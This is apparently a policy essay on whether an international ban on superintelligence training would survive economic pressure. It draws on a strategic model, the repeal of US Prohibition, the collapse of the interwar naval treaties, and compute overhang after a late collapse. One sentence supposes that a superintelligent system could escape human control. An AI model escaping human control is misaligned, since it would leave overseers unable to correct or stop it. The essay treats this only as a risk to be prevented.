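Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of AI has been rising. They point to expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which weakens that part of their evidence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for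 a ban.

The model also describes a different kind of pause, after which states still eventually build superintelligence and one of them wins safely. A permanent ban would remove this prize. States would then need to be more afraid to keep the agreement, unless they preferred today's balance of power to an even chance of total victory or defeat. Each state in the model chooses only once, so the model also cannot show whether states would keep their word for a century. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out elections and other domestic politics, through which slow growth would affect a ban.

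The last row of the table shows that when safety research makes racing less dangerous, a state needs a higher C to keep a mutual pause. A successful safety programme could therefore weaken the ban well before its own researchers thought superintelligence was safe to build.

### The end of Prohibition

The American ban on alcohol is the clearest example of an economic crisis, in this case the Great Depression, helping to end a ban that looked permanent. It took effect in January 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment, and no constitutional amendment had ever been repealed. In 1930, Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its sponsors, said there was as much chance of repeal as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in 1933.

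The need for tax revenue was one of the main reasons Prohibition was repealed. Before the federal income tax began in 1913, alcohol had supplied around a third of federal revenue. The income tax made Prohibition affordable, but income tax revenue fell by more than half during the Great Depression. In March 1933, months before repeal was complete, Congress legalised weak beer and taxed it at $5 a barrel. By 1934, alcohol taxes supplied about 9% of federal revenue.

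Other causes had already weakened Prohibition before the Depression. Many Americans drank illegally, gangsters grew rich and campaigners had spent years organising for repeal. The Depression gave politicians an urgent reason to end the ban, which many voters already wanted.

An AI ban would differ from Prohibition in two ways. Americans knew what legal alcohol was like and how much tax it could raise, whereas people under an AI ban could only guess what superintelligence would bring. A government that regretted legalising alcohol could also have banned it again, but no government could reverse a decision to allow superintelligence if the system escaped human control.

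### The end of the naval limits

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a closer comparison because rival powers had to comply with them. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each have five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on smaller warships.

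Japanese nationalists resented the lower limit. A gunman shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in 1930, soon after he pushed the London treaty through, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. The Depression had ruined many Japanese farmers, which helped the nationalists win support. But Japan's economy was recovering strongly by December 1934, when the government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Ambition and resentment therefore seem to have mattered more than poverty.

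Japan used the notice period to design the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000. Builders began work on it in 1937, the first year without limits. The draft AI agreement has a better rule for departures, because a country must give up or disable its large clusters before it leaves. Inspectors would still find it hard to stop that country from planning what to build next.

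Economic hardship can also make governments more willing to accept a treaty. The naval powers signed the first two agreements partly to save money. But battleships brought in no income, whereas advanced AI could make its owner rich, so an economic crisis would be more likely to turn governments against an AI ban than against limits on warships.

### What a late collapse would do

If a ban collapsed, companies could switch chips from running old models to training new ones within weeks. Even if chips had not improved during the ban, developers could far exceed its Strict Threshold. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 770 times the threshold.

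Compute overhang and better methods would make the jump larger. The table shows how much more effective training the same money would buy after a ban than on the day the ban began.

| Progress during the ban | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices halve every 10 years, methods improve 1.01x a year | 5 times | 53 times |
| Chip prices halve every 5 years, methods improve 1.1x a year | 108 times | About 120,000 times |
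| Chip prices halve every 2.5 years, methods improve 1.1x a year | About 1,700 times | About 120 million times |

A ban that collapsed after 50 years could leave the world in more danger than if there had never been a ban. Without a ban, developers could learn from the failures of each generation of models. After a collapse, several countries might try to make up the missed development at the same time, each afraid that another would finish first. Engineers who had trained large models would have retired, and the inspectors might have lost their legal powers.

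The strongest reply is that safety researchers would have had those 50 years to work. Suppose that a sudden race multiplies the risk from superintelligence by J, while safety research reduces it by a fraction r each year. After T years, the ban has still lowered the risk if:

J × (1 − r)^T < 1

If the ban's collapse triples the risk and safety research reduces it by 5% a year, the ban must last about 21 years before it lowers the risk overall. At 1% a year, it must last about 109 years. But the factor by which a collapse multiplies the risk would probably grow during the ban as chips and methods improved, so safety research would have to outpace that growth too.

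Nobody knows whether safety research could keep up this pace. Researchers could spend decades working out how existing models reach their answers, which would be valuable if future systems worked in similar ways. But they could not test their methods on more capable systems, and a new kind of AI might make much of their work irrelevant. Governments might also stop funding the research once superintelligence no longer seemed close.

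### Letting people keep existing AI

Barnett argues that a ban should let people keep using existing AI because it would then do less economic harm and face less political opposition. Voters would not lose tools they rely on at work or have become attached to at home. Companies would also have less reason to lobby for repeal. Some might come to support the ban, since no competitor could legally train a better model than theirs.

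Companies need large numbers of chips to run existing models, and they could use the same chips for training if the ban collapsed. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the speed of links between chips, though any country that left the agreement might remove the limits.

Once most companies had adopted existing AI, it would also do less to relieve the pressure to end the ban. By then, chips might be much cheaper, and fewer people would remember why governments had imposed the ban.

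Governments could prepare for pressure to end the ban by agreeing in advance how to end it. For example, if they agreed that superintelligence could be safe, they could raise the training limit tenfold every two years and test the new models at each step. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take six years, and inspectors could stop the process if a model behaved dangerously. The draft agreement has no such schedule, so its members would have to negotiate one while some were already threatening to leave.
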